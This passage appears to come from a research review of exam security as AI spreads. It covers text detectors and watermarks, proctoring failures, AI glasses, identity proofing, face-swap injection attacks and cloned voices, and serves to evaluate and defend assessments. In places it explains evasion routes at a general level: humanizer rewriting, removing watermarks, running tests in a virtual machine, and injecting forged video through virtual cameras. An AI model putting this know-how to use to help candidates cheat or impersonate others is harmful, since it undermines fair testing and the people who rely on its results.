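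All the detectors used perplexity, with the old and freely available GPT-2 as the reference model. Each did well on essays from the model it was trained to detect. Detectors trained on essays from GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 or o3-mini also worked on essays from the other four, with AUROCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9, but did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5. Detectors trained on either of those two worked on the other but generalised poorly to the older five.

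Hao reports AUROCs rather than error rates. Under the normal-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 catches only about 13% of AI essays at a 1% false positive rate. A hundred human test essays are also too few to establish a rate that low. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 3%.

A detector trained on essays from all seven models recognised each model's essays very well, and Hao recommends this approach. The advice is sensible, but the programme would have to retrain the detector whenever an important model comes out. The experiment also used the same two questions for training and testing, and asked the models only for an essay of about 500 words. It did not test essays for which a candidate had asked the model to include a few mistakes and use a plainer style.

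### Essays that candidates retype or alter

Candidates who use an AI answer in the Duolingo English Test have to retype it instead of pasting it. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Cheating on Open-Ended Writing Tasks on Language Proficiency Tests* (Niu, Yancey and colleagues, 2024) showed that retyping makes the text look more human, because candidates misspell, skip and replace words, and may add an opening sentence or run out of time.

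To build a detector that would not simply equate mistakes with human authorship, the researchers inserted errors into GPT-4 answers and had GPT-4 correct the errors in human answers. They then trained the detector to treat the two versions of each text as similar. Finally, the detector labelled real test responses, and the researchers used some of those labels for further training.

They had no confirmed set of copy-typed AI answers to test the new detector on, so they used 5,000 responses per quarter, starting in 2022, from sessions in which proctors had found some violation. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of honest responses, the detector flagged a growing share of these responses over time, as one would expect if more candidates were using chatbots. It also flagged more of them than GPTZero or an older OpenAI detector. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but it doesn't show what share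 of the AI answers the detector missed. A year later, Duolingo's Niu and colleagues followed with their keystroke detector.

Software that rewrites AI text to sound human is a bigger problem for detectors than typos. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), more than 96% of AI rewrites of published abstracts got past both Pangram and GPTZero after being run through such software. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) graded texts on eight levels, from fully human to fully AI-written and disguised, and found that most detectors did badly on texts written with partial AI help, especially human drafts that a model had revised.

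### Bias against non-native writers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues reported that detectors were unfair to people writing in a second language. They ran seven detectors on human-written essays, 91 by Chinese students for the TOEFL, an English test, and 88 by American eighth-graders. As Al Ali and colleagues recount, the average false positive rate was 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the American ones. The seven detectors unanimously misclassified about a fifth of the TOEFL essays as AI-written.

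Liang and colleagues blamed low perplexity, since a writer with a small vocabulary makes more predictable word choices. They supported this with an experiment also described in Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. So the detectors were responding to word choice, and using AI to edit a human-written essay could make it look less AI-written.

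The size of the gap is less certain, because the groups also differed in age, country and task. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided that problem by comparing 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers with human-edited versions of the same manuscripts. On texts from before ChatGPT, editing raised the false positive rate of one open detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. Across 13 open detectors, the rate on the unedited texts ranged from 0% to 100%. Polishing their English can therefore make honest writers more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on the detector.

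Later evidence on current commercial and specialised detectors is more reassuring. Jiang and colleagues at ETS trained detectors on GRE essays, achieved close to 100% accuracy, and compared native and non-native writers. Hao, a co-author, says the large sample showed that a carefully developed detector need not be biased. ETS has an interest in that conclusion, but outside researchers found something similar. For *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

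Isley and colleagues' data also show why a difference in flag rates between groups isn't enough to prove bias. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, although the programme banned AI. GPTZero had flagged almost nobody before ChatGPT, so most of that gap probably reflects real AI use, including translation.

Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of Czech detector. Non-native essays had higher entropy than native ones, apparently because Czech grammar offers many chances for errors, which make a text less predictable. Detectors therefore aren't inevitably biased against people writing in a second language, but a programme can't assume that its own detector is unbiased. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company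 Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Many timed test answers are that short. The paper also mentions concerns that detectors misjudge autistic writers, but the evidence for this is so far anecdotal.

### Templates and scripted speech

Candidates can also submit somebody else's words without using AI. In English tests, some memorise a template, an essay full of impressive phrases with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector built for the Pearson Test of English. The detector compares a response with a list of known templates, tolerating small differences, and measures how much of the text comes from neither a template nor the question.

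On 106 test essays, the detector flagged 32 of the 55 that human experts considered heavily templated and none of the other 51. With so few essays in the second group, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 6%. The experts' labels were also uncertain. In a separate exercise with 4,000 essays, two readings of the same essay agreed on whether it contained a template in only 77% of cases. Raters often recognised a template only after seeing nearly the same essay several times.

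After Pearson put the detector into use, its detection rate fell steadily. Candidates had moved to new templates, and online advisers were telling them that the algorithm had changed. Detections jumped after each update and then declined again. One encouraging effect was that more advisers began telling candidates to address the question and write correct English.

ETS looks for prepared responses by comparing candidates' responses with each other, so it doesn't need to have the source. *AutoESD* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the version for essays. *AutoSSD* (Fauss, Hao and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to speaking tests, where some candidates recite a script. Its system transcribes the recordings, measures how much wording each pair of responses shares, and passes pairs above a threshold to human experts. The experts are essential because, as with typing records, comparing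 millions of pairs produces false matches even at a very low error rate.

This works when many customers of one coaching school recite the same script. A chatbot can write a different script for each of them, which leaves much less overlap. ETS could compare transcripts with a pool of AI answers, as GPTCollider does for essays, but candidates paraphrase as they speak and transcription adds errors.

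### Why watermarks help so little

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's developer adds to text as the model generates it. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours green ones. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about seven. A human text would contain at least 140 by chance only about once in 100 million.

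If the candidate replaces half the tokens, the expected count falls to about 120, and a count that high happens by chance about once in 400 times. Asking a second model to rewrite the essay can remove the pattern entirely. More importantly, the examiner depends on the developer to add the watermark and provide a way to check it, while the candidate can choose a model without one. Such models will remain available because nobody can add a watermark to the open models people have already downloaded. Finding a watermark can therefore be strong evidence against a careless candidate, but not finding one is almost no evidence that the candidate worked unaided.

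### What a text score can prove about one person

There is a limit to what any detector can learn from words alone. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) cites a proof by Sadasivan and colleagues that detection must get worse as AI writing becomes more like human writing. The bound is

$$\text{AUROC} \leq \frac{1}{2} + D - \frac{D^2}{2}$$

where D, the total variation distance, is 0 if humans and the model produce every possible text equally often and 1 if their texts never coincide. At D = 0.5, no detector can exceed 0.875. Longer texts usually increase D, so the proof doesn't rule out good detectors for essays.

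A flag from a good detector can be strong evidence. Suppose a detector catches 40% of AI essays and flags 0.1% of honest ones. Among 1,000 candidates, 80 of whom used AI, it would flag 32 of the AI users and about one honest candidate, so 97% of its flags would be correct. If only ten had used AI, 80% would be correct.

But the 0.1% false-positive rate is an average over honest candidates, and the rate for a particular candidate may be higher. If a candidate's natural style would trigger the detector 5% of the time, a flag raises the probability of AI use from 8% to only about 41%. The examiner usually can't know a candidate's individual rate unless the programme holds other writing by the same person.

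A second detector adds limited assurance because both may react to the same features of the text. Detectors can also disagree. Of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified 108 as human. Human readers are not an adequate substitute for detectors either, since admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study achieved an AUROC of only 0.70 when measured against GPTZero's verdicts.

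Overlap with a template, another candidate's answer or a stored AI essay is easier to defend as evidence than a classifier's score, because the examiner can put the two texts side by side and the candidate can dispute the match. A low score also doesn't prove that a candidate worked without AI. In the example above, the classifier misses 48 of the 80 candidates who used AI, so about 5% of the unflagged essays are AI-written.

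## Watching the candidate remotely and in test centres

Proctoring is the supervision of a test by people, software or both. It aims to prevent hidden help or catch it during the test, whereas a text detector judges an answer after the candidate has submitted it. Testing bodies usually combine several layers of proctoring because help can reach a candidate by many routes and no single layer covers them all.

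### What each layer can see

A locked browser fills the screen with the test and stops the candidate from opening other windows, copying or pasting. It blocks a chatbot in another tab, and it would probably have stopped the browser extensions that Akçapınar suspected in the supervised laboratory exam. It doesn't affect a phone or a second computer. A candidate who owns the test computer may also get around the lock, for instance by running the test in a virtual machine (a simulated computer in a window) and using the real computer freely outside it.

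Screen recording lets a reviewer look afterwards for a chatbot opened on the test computer, but it doesn't show what happens on other devices. Some AI helpers also display their answers in a window that the operating system leaves out of recordings.

Webcams and microphones can reveal another person, a whispered question or an empty chair. But a laptop's webcam normally shows only the candidate's head and shoulders and the wall behind, so a phone on the lap or beside the screen stays out of view. Some systems add eye tracking, which can suggest that a candidate is reading from something off-screen, though people also look away to think. With others, the candidate films the room before starting but can still fetch a phone later.

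A second camera, usually a phone propped up to one side, can cover the webcam's largest blind spot by showing the hands, the desk and the screen. It won't show a tiny earpiece, or a helper in the next room who sees the questions through a cable from the candidate's computer.

A live proctor watching the video can ask to see the desk or stop the exam, but often supervises several people at once. If a proctor divides their attention evenly among ten candidates, they have about a one in ten chance of looking at the right window when a candidate glances quickly at a phone, and they still have to recognise what they see. A reviewer watching a recording later can replay the moment as often as necessary, but can't ask for a better camera angle. If the programme reviews only the sessions that its software flags, the reviewer will miss any cheating in the others.

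The main advantage of a test centre is that the candidate no longer chooses the room, the equipment or who is nearby. Staff can lock away phones, search pockets and seat candidates at machines that can't reach a chatbot. *Administration of the American Board of Anesthesiology’s virtual APPLIED Examination* explains that the board bans electronic devices from its assessment centre but can't enforce such a ban in candidates' homes, where it had to presume that they would act honestly. A centre doesn't prevent item preknowledge, though, and it stops a proxy only if the identity check at the door works.

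### Undercover tests of proctors

Records of caught cheating don't show how much proctors miss, so the security company Caveon tested them with planned violations. Certification and licensing bodies hired its trained testers, called secret shoppers, to book real exam sessions and attempt common violations, such as reading notes or using a phone. Caveon's *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) reports that across more than 100 exam administrations, proctors missed over 90% of the planned violations, both remotely and in test centres. When they did notice one, they usually gave a verbal warning and let the exam continue.

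| | Test centres | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 97% got notes or other banned items through check-in, and everyone who brought them in used them | 91% kept notes within reach and used them unnoticed |
| Phone in the room | 52% | 100% |
| Phone use | 85% of those with a phone photographed questions | Just over half used the phone |
| Phone users caught | 18%, always after taking the photos | At most 4% |
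| Other people and breaks | No figure | 60% finished with another person in the room, and 31% left the camera's view and returned unchallenged |

Test centres did better than remote proctors on phone use, the violation that allows the closest comparison between the two settings. Fewer testers in the centres had a phone to use, and staff caught more of those who used one. But Caveon doesn't say how many tests there were in either setting. If there were 50 in each, centre staff caught four or five people and remote proctors about one, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

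Caveon has a commercial interest in these results. The same announcement promotes Observer, its monitoring product, as an alternative to ordinary proctoring. The company's two accounts of the data also differ. The press release, from March 2026, describes a recently completed study of exams in the United States. Kim's *Caveon Secret Shopping Data Release* describes tests across several countries and says that Caveon presented the combined results at a conference in 2024. Some of the data must therefore be older than the press release suggests. The clients also weren't a random sample, since a body already worried about its security has more reason to pay for such a test.

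A secret shopper also risks nothing by cheating, whereas a real candidate risks a career. One of Caveon's testers said that proctors may deter most people, but anyone "a little bit bold" can get away with anything. The figures therefore measure how often proctors notice determined cheating, not how many candidates cheat in a supervised exam.

No published result covers a tester who asked an AI for answers. A phone that can photograph a question can also send it to a chatbot, but the candidate then has to look at the phone again to read the reply, which gives the proctor a second chance to notice. Kim's explanations for the misses give little reason to think proctors would use that chance. Remote proctors monitor several video windows and chats at once, centre staff escort people to breaks while watching several screens, and ending an exam means paperwork, refunds and an argument. Kim also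 notes that wand searches miss devices taped below the knee, and that a proctor may see no sign of an AI tool on a second device.

Independent experiments are much smaller. For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) recruited 30 computer science students at the University of Twente and asked six of them to cheat in a test monitored by Proctorio, a widely available system that automatically flags suspicious behaviour. It identified none of the six as cheating. According to a news report reproduced on downes.ca, the software recorded an irregularity for some of them, but also recorded the same one for honest students. It also missed the audio calls that some of the cheats made, but flagged students in noisy rooms.

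A human reviewer who checked the data and video caught only one of the six, mainly because the webcam showed nothing below the chest and the film of the room was often blurry. One in six looks close to Caveon's figure, but with so few people the true rate could be anything from below 1% to about 64%. The students were also unusually good with computers. A Proctorio spokesperson responded by citing three other studies with larger samples.

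Supervision can change behaviour even when it catches few people. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* reviews 14 recent comparisons of scores with and without proctoring, nine of which found lower scores with proctoring. This is consistent with supervision deterring cheating, though nerves may again explain part of the difference. The comparisons include webcams, automated software and people in the room, so they support using some supervision but don't show which kind is best.

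### AI glasses in the exam hall

Test centres mostly search candidates for phones and paper. AI glasses look much like ordinary ones, so a candidate can wear them in plain view. A small camera in the frame photographs the question, a wireless link sends the photo to a model, and the answer appears on a display in the lens or plays through a speaker near the ear.

Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) describes a trial in which engineers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used a pair of AI glasses to answer an undergraduate exam. The answers scored 92.5%, placing the glasses among the top five of more than 100 students. The trial does not show whether an invigilator would have noticed a student using them.

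Some candidates have tried to use smart glasses in exams. The University of Auckland disciplined a student for taking AI glasses into a test after organisers had banned smart devices. In Taiwan, inspectors caught an applicant to a leading medical school because the frame of the applicant's glasses was giving off heat. Invigilators in South Korea caught candidates with smart glasses in English tests on separate occasions in May 2026. In 2024, police in Japan referred a teenager to prosecutors for allegedly photographing university entrance exam questions with camera glasses and sharing them with people outside.

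Thomas Corbin, an assessment researcher at Deakin University, told Times Higher Education that most such cases come to light by chance, when someone sees something or reports a classmate. Auckland says its invigilators know what to look for. Ulrich Speidel, a computer scientist there, thinks the university has cheating under control for now but would lose that control once the same technology fits into a contact lens. Corbin thinks that point has already come, because earbuds and other small devices can do the same job.

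Test centres can make smart glasses much less useful by keeping out phones and having no open wireless network, because most current glasses rely on one or the other to reach a strong AI model. But the centres in Caveon's tests kept phones out only about half the time.

### Why three testing bodies chose centres

Despite these weaknesses, several testing bodies have decided that they can secure a centre better than a candidate's home. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global accountancy body, stopped selling new remote bookings for its on-demand exams in November 2025 and moved its scheduled exams to centres in March 2026. ACCA's *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams* attributes the change to concern about the security of remote exams "as technology evolves". City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* reports that ACCA's chief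 executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were becoming sophisticated faster than safeguards could keep up.

Bookings and scheduled exams remain remote in countries where ACCA has no centres, and one diploma, in sustainability, remains remote everywhere. ACCA says it can support candidates with disabilities in its centres. It gives no figures for misconduct in either setting, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem was.

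In August 2025, Krinsky announced in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China* that the Law School Admission Council (LSAC) would suspend online testing there after October because companies were promoting organised cheating on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2025), summarising a Reuters investigation, reported that such services charged $8,000 or more for a nearly perfect score. It said they hired people to take the test and memorise questions, and used hidden cameras to photograph both online and in-person exams. Testing in a centre therefore prevents remote help but may not stop people from photographing the questions.

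Six months later LSAC extended the change to almost everyone, starting with the August 2026 test. In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, Krinsky called centres another important deterrent but "not a panacea". The article also gave one of the few comparisons of the two settings. Remote candidates made up about 40% of test-takers but the majority of score holds, in which LSAC delays a result, often for a security check. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely as a candidate in a centre to have a score held.

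That figure is suggestive, but a hold is not a finding of cheating. Remote tests produce recordings that may prompt more checks, and technical faults at home may look suspicious. The organised services in China could also explain part of the difference, since LSAC offered no in-person test there.

Candidates can still take the LSAT remotely if they have approved medical or disability-related arrangements that a centre can't provide, such as a human reader who would disturb others, or if they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a centre with free places. Krinsky promised heightened security and a live human proctor for all of them in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. These exceptions should be few. LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026) reports that 99.7% of domestic candidates in November 2025 lived within three hours of a centre, and 93% within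 one hour.

The Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB), whose exams American social workers take to get a licence, was the fastest to reverse its move to online proctoring. In March 2026 it began piloting online proctoring for candidates who lived at least 100 miles from a centre or had a health condition that made in-person testing unsafe. ASWB's *Online proctoring pilot suspended for Social Work Licensing Exams* (2026) announced that the pilot would stop on 31 July, after one cheating attempt. The security system detected the attempt, the proctor halted the exam, and ASWB invalidated the score and reported the candidate to the local licensing board.

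The detection may show that the system worked, but the proctors may also have missed other attempts. If they caught only one attempt in ten, as in Caveon's tests, ten attempts would produce about one detection. There may also have been only one attempt. ASWB doesn't say how many people took the exam remotely, so nobody can calculate a rate.

The decision makes more sense as a judgement about how much harm a single failure could do. When ASWB launched the pilot, it warned that exposed questions would damage the exam's ability to measure competence, and that it might have to stop the pilot if someone seriously compromised security. A candidate who photographs the questions can harm everyone who later takes the same exam. Only a small group was eligible, so ASWB may reasonably have decided that the risk was too high for the number of people the pilot helped.

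### The case for staying remote

Duolingo argues that its remote test is safer than a test centre. It records every session in full, so a reviewer can go back to the recording, whereas cheating that a centre's proctor misses may leave no trace. Software looks for copy-typing and for similar answers across thousands of sessions. Reviewers see sessions anonymously and after the fact, which makes them harder to bribe than centre staff, some of whom have helped candidates cheat for money.

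This is marketing, and the company offers no comparative data with it. The argument about bribery still holds, because a corrupt invigilator can let candidates cheat even in a locked room. Most of the other advantages don't require the candidate to be at home. A centre can record its rooms and screens, log every key press and compare answers across sites. It would then have the same kinds of evidence as Duolingo and would also control the computer. That evidence is incomplete, though, because Duolingo's keystroke detector misses many people who copy-type.

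A large pool of questions helps protect remote tests against theft. If a test draws 40 questions at random from a pool of 10,000, someone who photographs a whole session exposes 0.4% of the pool, and the next candidate will see an average of only 0.16 stolen questions. The overlap will be greater in an adaptive test, which chooses each question according to earlier answers and so uses some questions more often than others, but the photographs will still help far less than if everyone sat the same paper. However, a large pool is equally useful in a test centre, and it does not protect against a model that can answer questions it has never seen.

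Access is the strongest reason to keep a remote option. PQ magazine's *ACCA withdrawal of remote invigilated exams makes the national newspapers* (2025) quoted students who said that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. One student faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam. LSAC's reassuring travel figures cover only domestic candidates. LSAC had no centres in mainland China, so ending the online test meant ending the LSAT there altogether.

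Test centres also cost money. Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), an overview from a British law firm, asks whether accountancy bodies can afford halls and invigilators in the long term. It notes that another large body, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, still allows some online exams. The Association of Taxation Technicians has kept online exams too, with webcam monitoring and an explicit ban on AI.

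Candidates seem to mind remote proctoring less than they used to. In *Re-Examining the Examiners*, Hutchinson, Ly and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 people in the United States who had taken a remotely proctored exam and compared their answers with those of 102 people in a 2020 study. Over 70% thought the software struck an acceptable balance between privacy and integrity, up from 41%. Just over half (53%) preferred online exams to traditional ones, mainly for convenience.

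Some of this shift may come from asking different people. Nearly three quarters of the 2020 participants were aged 18 to 24, compared with fewer than one in ten of the later group, most of whom were no longer students. Hutchinson and colleagues found no difference in privacy attitudes between students and others in their sample. This makes the explanation less likely, but the sample contained too few students to rule it out. They also found that reviews of proctoring extensions in Google's web store still averaged about 1.5 stars out of five. The survey measured what people accept, not whether proctoring works, and several participants said they could get around it.

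### Comparing scores at home and in centres

If remote proctoring allowed much more cheating, remote candidates should score higher than equally able candidates tested in person. *Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores* compared 2,571 trainee surgeons who took an exam under remote proctoring with 1,834 who took it in person. The remote group averaged 162.2 correct answers out of 267, and the in-person group averaged 163.0. Allowing for chance, any true advantage for the remote group was at most about half a question, or 0.025 standard deviations.

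The relation Δ = p × g turns this into a limit on cheating. If each candidate who cheated gained one standard deviation and the groups were equally able, remote proctoring can't have raised the share who cheated by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The limit is tight, but the exam tracks trainees' progress and doesn't decide who gets a licence, so trainees had less reason to cheat. They also took it before ChatGPT existed.

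*Remote versus on-site proctored exam* covers a higher-stakes test, for admission to training in general practice. Its 472 remote and 121 on-site candidates got similar results. But with groups that size, a real difference of 0.2 standard deviations could easily go unnoticed, and that is as large as the average gap Steger and colleagues found for unsupervised tests. The study also dates from the pandemic, before candidates had chatbots.

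Records of confirmed cheating don't settle the matter either. The American anaesthesiology board found no cheating in its virtual exam, while it typically invalidates two or three in-person written exams a year for rule-breaking. But candidates in the virtual exam talk to examiners in real time, so the two exams offer different opportunities to cheat. *Administration of the American Board of Anesthesiology’s virtual APPLIED Examination* also warns that a lack of evidence of cheating is not evidence that none occurred.

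The case for centres therefore rests more on how hidden help works than on measured results. A well-run centre removes the candidate's own computer, the second screen and the helper in the next room, which are the easiest routes for AI help and the hardest to detect by webcam. This is a good reason to prefer centres for licensing exams, provided they search candidates properly. If half of the candidates determined to cheat can bring in a phone, the centre loses much of its advantage, and everyone still has to travel there.

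A better comparison would randomly assign candidates to either setting and send undercover testers with the same AI tools to both. The LSAT's move to test centres may provide a rougher comparison. The ABA Journal's *After cheating scandal, LSAT moves to in-center testing this summer* interviewed Mike Spivey, an admissions consultant, who wondered how many people would reach the top score bands in future. A sharp fall in that number would suggest cheating in the remote test, as long as the mix of candidates and question difficulty stayed about the same.

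## Checking who is present when faces and voices can be synthesised

A test centre or a remote proctor can keep out every phone and still test the wrong person. Identity proofing establishes that the candidate is the person who booked the test. Staff at a centre can compare the candidate's face with a passport, but a remote programme has only photographs and a video stream, both of which software can now fake.

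### Document, face and liveness

Remote identity proofing usually starts with a document. The candidate photographs a passport or driving licence, and software checks it for signs of forgery. Face-matching software then compares the portrait on the document with a new picture of the candidate. A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Some programmes repeat the face match and liveness check during the test.

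NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, set limits on the errors at each step. NIST wrote them for online identity services rather than exams, but they are a useful yardstick:

| Step | Error | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | Accepting a forged document | 10% |
| Document check | Rejecting a genuine document | 10% |
| Face match | Accepting two different people as one (false match) | 1 in 10,000 |
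| Face match | Rejecting two pictures of the same person (false non-match) | 1 in 100 |
| Liveness check | Accepting an impostor's fake | Below 7% |

A stricter face-matching threshold accepts fewer impostors (false matches) but rejects more genuine candidates (false non-matches). NIST's benchmark for border-control photos is very strict on impostors. ROC (2025), a vendor, describes the benchmark's ranking as based on the false non-match rate, with the false match rate held at one in a million.

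A system running at NIST's limits would reject about 110 of 1,000 honest candidates at the document check or the face match, so any programme needs people to handle those cases.

Many commercial systems don't meet such standards. The US Department of Homeland Security tested some in 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven document checkers accepted too many forgeries. One rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones.

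Face matching went better. The department tested 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers and ordinary smartphones, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten met the minimum standards, though three vendors' systems rejected more than half of the genuine pairs.

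However, a proxy test-taker is unlikely to be a random stranger. On the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. At that ratio, a system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would accept about one similar impostor in 900. If a proxy service had 100 such people, there would be roughly a 10% chance that the software would accept at least one of them.

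Identity checks mainly defend against thieves who use somebody's documents without permission. A candidate who hires a proxy cooperates with the impostor, so the passport is genuine and passes the document check. NIST also requires a notice to the person named on the document, who can then report a fraud, but here that person is part of the fraud. The candidate can also complete the opening checks in person and then let the proxy take over.

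### Faking the scene or faking the signal

A presentation attack puts something false in front of a working camera, such as a printed photo, a video on a tablet or a mask. An injection attack bypasses the camera by inserting forged video between the lens and the software that checks it, for instance through a program that the computer treats as a webcam.

A liveness check built for presentation attacks may look for a flat surface, the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen, none of which appear in injected video. Asking the candidate to turn their head defeats a recording, which can't respond. But Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that a live face swap can transfer the movements of the person using it, so checking the movement alone isn't enough.

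Even presentation attacks get past many products. In the same government programme, only one of 12 passive systems, which just analyse the picture, met the minimum standard for catching fakes. That system missed 1.7% of fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three of six active systems, which ask the user to do something, met the standard. One of those three caught every fake but rejected 6% of genuine users.

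The international standard for this kind of test, ISO/IEC 30107-3, doesn't cover injection, so a product can pass it and still be vulnerable to forged video. NIST's 7% limit relies on that standard, but the guidelines add requirements for injection. Providers must look for virtual cameras and tampered devices, analyse the video for signs of forgery, and use authenticated, protected connections. If a human operator is on the call, the procedure must include unpredictable requests, such as moving an object between the camera and the face.

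NIST sets no maximum error rate for detecting injected video. Providers only have to document how many test forgeries they missed and disclose the figures on request. The guidelines recommend, but don't require, checking that the camera or device is genuine. This would make injection much harder, but a programme would still need the older liveness checks because a genuine camera can film a screen.

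The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published a European specification for testing injection defences, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in 2024. Its 2026 edition leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC standard, so a buyer should ask for results under both. An international equivalent, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), was a working draft in June 2025. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the international version is due for publication in 2027 and that the testing laboratory iBeta now offers tests against the European specification.

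A product can pass such a test after facing only a small number of attacks. FaceTec's *3rd Party Testing Report* (2025), a vendor's summary of its laboratory results, lists one test in which its product rejected all 48 injection attacks. Even if those 48 were a random sample of what attackers do, the true miss rate could be as high as 6%. The test also couldn't include tools that appeared after it was run.

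### Spotting a live face swap

Criminals already use synthetic video in live calls. Fraunhofer's *A real-time warning system for fake videoconferences* describes a 2025 case in which a finance chief in Singapore transferred about $500,000 after a Zoom call with AI-generated participants, including a fake boss. (The authorities later recovered the money.)

Firc and colleagues ran one of the few tests of live face swaps against a liveness check. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 in which one of two face-swap programs replaced their face. In each session, the volunteer first held still for two seconds. They then performed a random series of actions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face, while a detector not trained on either program scored the video.

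The detector's AUROC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged its scores over the actions. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 25% of swaps in the first case and about 81% in the second, at a 1% false positive rate. Head turns seemed to help most, though six people are too few to rank the actions reliably. With one of the programs, detection was worse when volunteers covered part of their face than when they held still. The researchers had set that program up to cope with objects in front of the face, so a challenge that exposed older swaps may be useless against newer ones.

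The complete system missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions, or 11%. If ten of 1,000 candidates used a face swap, a system with those error rates would catch nearly all ten but also reject about 110 honest candidates. With only 36 genuine sessions, the true false-rejection rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%.

The swaps also took longer to satisfy the check, with a median of 3.6 or 4.0 seconds per action compared with 3.1 for genuine users. The delay is weak evidence on its own (AUROC 0.732), and an honest candidate with a slow computer could show a similar one.

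Detectors that do well on one collection of fakes often fail on another. *PulseGuard* (2026) re-tested a detector that looks for signs of a pulse in the face. Its developers had reported an AUROC of 0.999 on older face swaps, but it scored only 0.576 on newer synthetic talking faces. Compression also makes detection less accurate, because it removes fine detail that many detectors rely on. In *SynthForensics* (2026), heavy compression cut the average AUROC of 15 detectors on one set of videos from 0.684 to 0.454, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

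A testing body has an advantage over a social network in detecting fakes because it knows who the candidate is supposed to be. *MOTIF* (2026) describes a detector that models a particular person's face. The detector lost 4.6 points of AUROC under heavy compression, while general detectors lost an average of 24.6. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and Miyagawa, 2025) also reports better detection when the video is compared with a registered photo. Both approaches need a trustworthy reference, which a programme could record in a test centre.

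Human proctors can't be relied on to spot deepfakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people correctly judged 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones, and were equally confident about both. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used an older set of face swaps, and people recognised only 50% of the fakes. They still did better overall than the algorithm in the study, which called 86% of the real videos fake. Knowing the person may not help. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) were right about only 23% of high-quality fakes of familiar people. All three studies used recorded clips, whereas a proctor on a live call can ask the candidate to move.

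### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service. Listeners judged a clone and a recording of the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether single clips were real or AI-generated, they recognised 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. In a speaking test, oral exam or interview, an examiner who compares a candidate's voice with an earlier recording by ear would therefore miss most clones.

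Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people in an online game. Players identified 71% of fake voices, about the same as in a similar study in 2021, but only 64% of real voices, down from 73%. If ten of 1,000 candidates used a cloned voice, an examiner with those error rates would suspect seven of the ten and about 355 honest people. Half the clips in the game were fake, so an examiner who expected few fakes would probably suspect fewer people but also miss more clones.

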